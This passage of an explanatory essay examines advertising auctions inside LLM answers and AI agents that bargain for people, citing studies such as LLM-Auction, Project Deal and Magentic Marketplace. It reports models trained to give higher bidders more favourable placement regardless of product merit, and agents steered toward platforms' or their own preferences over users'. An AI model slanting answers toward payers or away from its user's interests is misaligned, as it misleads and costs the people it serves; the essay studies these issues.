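Later designs work with larger units of text. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) includes a simple baseline that multiplies each bid by a random number and picks the highest result. The random numbers are chosen so that an advertiser's chance of winning is proportional to its bid, which means a $3 bid beats a $1 bid three times out of four. For each click, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

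*LLM-Auction* (2025) trains the model itself to respond to bids. In one test, the sellers of American ginseng and of a "progesterone tea" competed for space in an answer. Before training, the bids had almost no effect on the answer, whether the ginseng seller bid 41 and the tea seller bid 1, or the tea seller raised its bid to 100. After training, the model gave the higher bidder more prominence and a more favourable position, although neither product had changed. The paper counts this as a success, because advertisers won't pay for an auction in which their bids have no effect.

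*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) adds a safeguard by having unpaid material, such as a Wikipedia page, compete with the advertisers for each segment of the answer, so the model can write a segment without an advertisement. Each advertiser's best strategy in the auction is to bid what the placement is worth to it.

Such an auction encourages advertisers to be truthful only in their bids. The most an advertiser should pay for a click is its profit per sale times the chance that a click leads to a sale. If one click in four leads to a sale, the seller of the honestly described plastic case can bid up to $1, the seller of the silicone case up to $2.25, and the seller of the plastic case described as silicone up to $3. These bids are all truthful, but the highest comes from the seller whose customers lose money.

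### Advertising in chatbots in 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, showing them to logged-in adults on its free and cheapest paid tiers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads are labelled, separate from the answer and absent from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The company also promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you."

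EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that separate systems choose the ads and write the replies, and that a language model reads the conversation to suggest suitable ads. If so, ChatGPT does not use the kind of auction that researchers have proposed for the text of answers. This separation should stop an advertiser from buying a particular sentence in a reply. But advertising revenue may still affect how OpenAI trains ChatGPT, for instance whether it trains ChatGPT to encourage people to keep shopping.

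OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes ad selection as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In a common version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. If a $4 bid has a relevance of 0.5 and a $3 bid has 0.8, the scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the $3 bidder wins and pays $2.50. Advertisers can also have the system optimize for purchases or other results instead of clicks.

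OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. The company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that by 31 August ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, and that most campaigns were bidding for clicks or results rather than views. In April, according to The Daily Upside, the company had said it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported deals with two outside ad-buying platforms. Google and Microsoft also place ads in their AI products, while Perplexity, an AI search company, has given them up, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026).

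In September OpenAI started testing "Sponsored Agents", which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. El and Zou's results are most relevant to this product, because here a model speaks for the seller. OpenAI has not said that it trains these agents on sales. If a business trained its agent on sales, the agent would learn from purchases that its own words had helped cause.

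### Whose willingness to pay the system learns from

The bids in these auctions measure what a click is worth to an advertiser, which depends partly on what customers will pay. Someone choosing a $3,000 sofa will tend to attract higher bids than someone looking for a second-hand chair, even if the chair matters more to its buyer, so wealth affects the result although users pay nothing.

Some useful answers attract no bids. If the best advice is to mend the old sofa or do without one, no furniture company will pay to show it to the user. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* includes unpaid material that could supply such answers, but only if the auction scores it by how much it helps the user. Advertisers' bids contain no information about that.

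Users' choices do give some evidence of how much they mind ads. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscription would stay free of ads. People who subscribe may dislike ads or may just want the better service, and many who dislike ads can't spare $20. Users on the free tier can also turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The number who do so would be better evidence, because poor users can give up messages as easily as rich ones.

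## AI agents that bargain for people

A shopper who distrusts a seller's chatbot could send their own AI agent to deal with it. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines such agents settling many of the conflicts that people now leave to law, politics or good manners. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child puts a high price on diesel fumes in their street. A delivery truck's agent responds by either paying the family and their neighbours or taking another route. Homeowners could also say how much they would want to be paid to accept an ugly new building, and a health insurer could offer a discount to customers who let it see what they eat.

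People rarely make such deals today because of transaction costs, the time and money it takes to find everyone involved, agree on terms and enforce them. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes AI as "collapsing" these costs. Suppose a factory gains $200 from working at night, and ten neighbours would each pay $50 for quiet, or $500 in total. Both sides could gain from a deal. But if organising the neighbours costs $40 a household, they would need $400 for that and at least $200 for the factory, which is more than they would pay. If agents can do it for $1 a household, the total falls to $210.

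Even when AI agents make negotiation easy, people can still leave others to pay. A neighbour whose agent falsely says he doesn't mind the noise gets the quiet for free if the others still pay. If seven of the ten neighbours try this, the other three can raise only $150, which is too little to stop the factory from running through the night.

### When the starting right decides the outcome

The idea goes back to a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. According to the Coase theorem, if people have clear rights, know what is at stake, and can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost, they will reach an efficient outcome no matter who starts with the right. An outcome is efficient if no further deal could benefit one side without hurting the other. In a stronger version of the theorem, they will reach the same outcome either way, but this also requires that holding the right doesn't change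 what people would pay or accept, as under quasi-linear utility.

Now suppose the factory has only one neighbour, who is poor. The neighbour would pay at most $50 for quiet but would need at least $400 to give it up. This is the same kind of gap between WTP and WTA as in the oil spill case.

| | Factory may work at night | Neighbour has a right to quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to change this | at least $200 to the factory | at least $400 to the neighbour |
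| Most the other side would pay | $50 | $200 |
| Result | Night work | Quiet |

There is no deal to make in either column, so both results are efficient, and a move from either to the other fails the Kaldor–Hicks test. Agents that negotiated perfectly and for free would not change either result. If the neighbour's figure were $300 in both columns, the night would be quiet whoever held the right, and the right would only determine whether the neighbour had to pay for the quiet.

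Krier accepts the point, calling the initial allocation "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". Krier would start from the rights that courts have already worked out and let democratic politics revise them. This is reasonable, but it leaves disputes like this one to the courts and legislatures whose burden the agents were supposed to reduce.

Krier suggests that governments pay for the agents of people on low incomes, as they pay for public defenders. A free agent would help the neighbour find deals and avoid bad ones, but the neighbour would still have only $50 to offer. Krier also considers giving everyone a basic allowance of computing credits or "agent wealth". If people could bid with this allowance, it would resemble the food banks' shares, and somebody would have to set the budgets.

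### Why fast agents still have reasons to lie

A homeowner who knows that a developer needs everyone's consent can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes that homeowners privately enter the least they would accept and that software turn their answers into a single offer. Everyone would receive the same price, so Krier argues that overstating their minimum can't increase anyone's payment and might prevent the deal.

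The homeowner whose figure sets the price can gain by overstating it. Suppose a project is worth $100,000 to the developer, and three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. A common price that satisfies them all must be at least $30,000, or $90,000 in total. If the third homeowner claims to need $33,000, the total rises to $99,000. The developer still agrees, and the third homeowner receives an extra $3,000.

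The developer could remove this temptation by fixing the price before anyone answers. But if the developer guesses too low and offers $25,000 each, the third homeowner will refuse, and a deal that would have benefited everyone will fail. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that such losses are hard to avoid. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether they should trade, no voluntary procedure, even one run on faster computers, can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

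As a further safeguard, Krier proposes taxing people on the price they claim. This would discourage bluffing, but the tax would also fall on a poor neighbour who honestly needs $400.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious about who would gain. They expect agents to reduce search costs and resist some of the tricks firms play on inattentive customers. But a firm that learns from an agent what its user would pay can charge that user more, so a good agent has to act on its user's WTP and sometimes hide it. They also expect platforms to supply many of the agents and possibly steer them towards the platforms' own interests.

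Voluntary deals can hurt people who would rather not take part. Suppose a health insurer charges everyone $100 a month, although half its customers cost it $60 and half cost it $140. It offers a $40 discount to anyone whose shopping data show that they are in the cheaper half. Most of that half accept, so the remaining customers cost about $140 each, and the insurer raises their premium to match. A customer in the cheaper half who values privacy at $50 a month first turns down the discount, but accepts once refusing means paying $80 more. They end up $10 a month worse off than before the offer, and their acceptance doesn't show that they value privacy at less than $40.

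### A market run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded people's real possessions. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its AI model, Claude, in interviews of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted it to negotiate. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded on the company's Slack without checking with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

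The company ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these gaps were 12 or 13 percent. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 in one version, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another.

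This is good evidence that the stronger model got better terms. People's instructions made much less difference. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid no less.

Participants rated how fair each deal was on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage.

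The fairness ratings support this, since $38 can seem fair to a seller who never learns that the bicycle could have sold for $65. The rankings are weaker evidence, because a test on 28 people would miss even a two-to-one preference for Opus more than half the time, and because someone may reasonably care more about which books they got than about saving $2.

Two small incidents suggest that the agents only partly understood what they were bargaining over. While looking for a bicycle, one employee's agent told the whole market that it had up to $100 to spend, which a careful buyer would have kept quiet. Another agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had. Anthropic found it uncanny how accurately the agent had modelled his tastes, but the agent had missed that a second snowboard would be worth much less to him than the first.

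The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and everyone started with the same $100, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when a rich person's agent bargains with a poor person's. The results do suggest that unequal agents could add to any advantage the rich person already has.

### What a hundred search results did

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger market at Microsoft with simulated customers and businesses. Each customer's agent looked for the cheapest restaurant or contractor that met all of the customer's requirements. The researchers valued a suitable order at twice its average price and an unsuitable one at zero. A customer who wanted outdoor seating and food with an average price of $20 would gain $22 from an $18 order at a suitable restaurant, but lose $18 if the restaurant had no outdoor seating.

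When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, though those built on the stronger commercial models still got better results than simply buying the cheapest order with the right dishes.

In a market of 300 businesses, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 and 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

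A market like that rewards businesses for answering quickly, even if agents know exactly what their users want. But the result may not last. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and suspect that their own design partly caused the problem. Newer models may well handle a hundred offers without trouble. The experiment also gave every agent its customer's valuation, which an agent outside a simulation would have to find out.

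### Whose valuations the agent uses

An agent that knows little about its user still has to choose, and its choices imply a willingness to pay. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, measured it by having three models pick between hotel rooms for a user they knew nothing about. Each model made 240 choices between rooms that differed in price, view and other features. The researchers then estimated how much each feature, and each extra Hong Kong dollar on the price, changed the odds that a model would pick a room. Dividing one by the other gives

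WTP for a feature = effect of the feature ÷ effect of one dollar off the price

The table compares some of the results with those of a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. The figures are in Hong Kong dollars, each worth about 13 US cents.

| Feature | Hotel guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
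| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |
| Smartphone for guests | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |

Reusens and colleagues stress that the guests aren't a standard of correctness, since a given user may not care about harbours at all. The differences between the models are more informative. Llama's valuation of free cancellation was almost four times Gemini's. All three models were given the same rooms and no information about the user, so these valuations can only have come from the models themselves.

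Telling a model about its user was of limited help. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the models' willingness to pay (WTP) for club access rose six- to tenfold. When the prompt described a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini always took the cheapest room, even when a few dollars more would have bought a much better one. For a business traveller whose company was paying, its WTP for club access was HK$92,562. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so a figure that high means Gemini had almost stopped considering price.

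A more glowing description of the harbour view also nearly doubled what Gemini would pay for it and more than quadrupled what the other two models would pay. A hotel could therefore raise an agent's WTP without improving the room or telling the guest anything about it.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways for people to tell an agent what they want. They had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, for real money, and then write instructions for an agent. One agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, saw only a person's choices, and another saw only the instructions. The agents then tried to predict which lotteries the person would choose from 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the one with the instructions 71 percent. Two past choices were as useful as the average set of instructions.

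Both agents learned something, since a coin toss would be right only half the time, but they still got more than a quarter of the choices wrong. Some of those errors may come from the participants' own inconsistency, because people don't always answer the same way when asked about similar gambles twice. When participants picked which agent should act for them, they chose the more accurate one no more often than chance. This result, from a sample larger than 28, supports Anthropic's worry that people can't tell how well an agent serves them.

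### Separating the user's preferences from the model's

Several papers from 2026 apply the economists' methods to the agents themselves. *XChoice* (2026) fits the same model of choice to people's decisions and to an AI's, then compares how much weight the people and the AI give each feature. This can show that an agent gives too much weight to hotel clubs even when it happens to book the right room. The comparison requires a record of what the user would have chosen, which a new user doesn't have.

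Suleymanov (2026) treats an agent's choices as a mixture. Some of the time the agent chooses as the user would, and the rest of the time it follows preferences of its own:

P(a) = λ × u(a) ÷ (sum of u) + (1 − λ) × v(a) ÷ (sum of v)

Here u(a) is the weight the user gives to option a, v(a) is the weight the AI agent gives it, and λ is how often the agent follows the user. The sums run over all available options. Suleymanov proves that, apart from special cases, an analyst can use the agent's choices alone to work out how similar the two sets of preferences are.

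An example shows how that is possible. Suppose the user gives a cheap room a weight of 4 and a club room a weight of 1, the AI does the reverse, and λ is one half. The agent picks each room half the time. If a room with a view is added, to which the user gives a weight of 15 and the AI a weight of 5, the agent picks the cheap room 15 percent of the time and the club room 22.5 percent. A single set of weights would have reduced both rooms' shares equally, so the difference shows that the choices come from two sets.

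The method has limits that matter for protecting users. Swapping u with v and λ with 1 − λ leaves every probability the same, so telling from the choices which preferences are the user's requires a further assumption. Real people also break the rule that a new option takes equally from the others, so an agent that faithfully copied such a person could appear to have its own agenda.

An agent can also fail its user by getting the facts wrong. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate factual errors from differences in preferences by asking a model how likely it thinks each outcome is before looking at what it chooses. Suppose that paying $60 more makes a $300 room refundable. For a user who only wants to save money, this is worth it if the chance of cancelling is above 20 percent. An agent that pays the $60 because it wrongly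 puts the chance at 30 percent has made a factual mistake. If it puts the chance at 10 percent and makes the same booking, it is treating the loss of $300 as though it were at least $600, which is a difference in preferences and needs a different fix.

*Choice via AI* (2026) adds that an agent may misread which options are available, so a bad choice may reflect neither its preferences nor the user's. These methods help audit an agent, but they all rely on choices it has already made.

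### Courtesy, turns and votes

Krier expects agents to start with small matters, such as the office thermostat or the chores in a shared flat. People already settle these without money, by taking turns, asking nicely or holding a vote. Little direct evidence shows what would happen to these habits if agents could put a price on every conflict. The day-care fines suggest that a price can weaken an obligation, but those parents paid a fine that someone else had imposed, not a price that agents had negotiated for them.

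The closest evidence so far is *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which surveyed what people would hand over to agents in 45 everyday and work situations. People were keener to automate a task if they expected to save money, and less keen if they feared losing something personally fulfilling. Many were happy for an agent to do much of the work but wanted to approve the result. Approving each result would be impractical if agents made a million small deals in the background, though users could approve general rules instead. The survey records what people say they want before they have experience with such agents.

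The rest is conjecture, but some of it follows from simple incentives. Suppose two flatmates take turns with the washing-up, and the richer one's agent begins offering $10 to skip a turn. The poorer one accepts every time because they want the $10. Both prefer each deal to no deal, but after a month the poorer flatmate is doing all the washing-up. Under turn-taking, the poorer flatmate didn't have to choose between a fair share of the work and money for rent. However, the payments do reveal something about how much each of them minds the work, which turn-taking did poorly.

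Paying people to stop a nuisance can also encourage others to start one. If the neighbours' agents will pay $15 a week to silence a leaf blower, someone without a garden could buy one for $60, collect the payments, and be in profit by the fifth week. A rule against noise, or the fear of being disliked, doesn't create this incentive.

Effort is also evidence of what people value. Shahidi and colleagues point to job applications, where AI has made tailored letters so easy to produce that employers receive floods of them and find it harder to choose. An apology to a neighbour could similarly become less informative if an agent can send one for every slammed door. In slides on the same paper, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) offer another counterpoint, Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy envelopes, because he enjoyed the errand that an agent would have saved him.

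Krier answers some of this well. Existing arrangements often fail, and a blanket ban treats an urgent trip like a frivolous one. An agent can also be generous on its user's behalf. In Krier's example, when a woman in labour needs to reach hospital, her neighbours' agents drop the price of clearing the road to zero, or pay her to use it, because the neighbours want her to get there. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would have the agents give everyone an equal vote regardless of wealth. The state would forbid catastrophic risks, such as engineered pathogens, rather than leave them to the market.

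The equal vote addresses much of the worry about wealth, but it gives up the information about how much people care, which was the reason for bargaining. Somebody must also decide which disputes go to a vote. If ten poor neighbours could raise only $5 each, the factory would win an auction by $200 to $50 and lose a vote by ten to one. Each side would want the procedure it expects to win, and they can't settle that by bidding, because they would already be using an auction.
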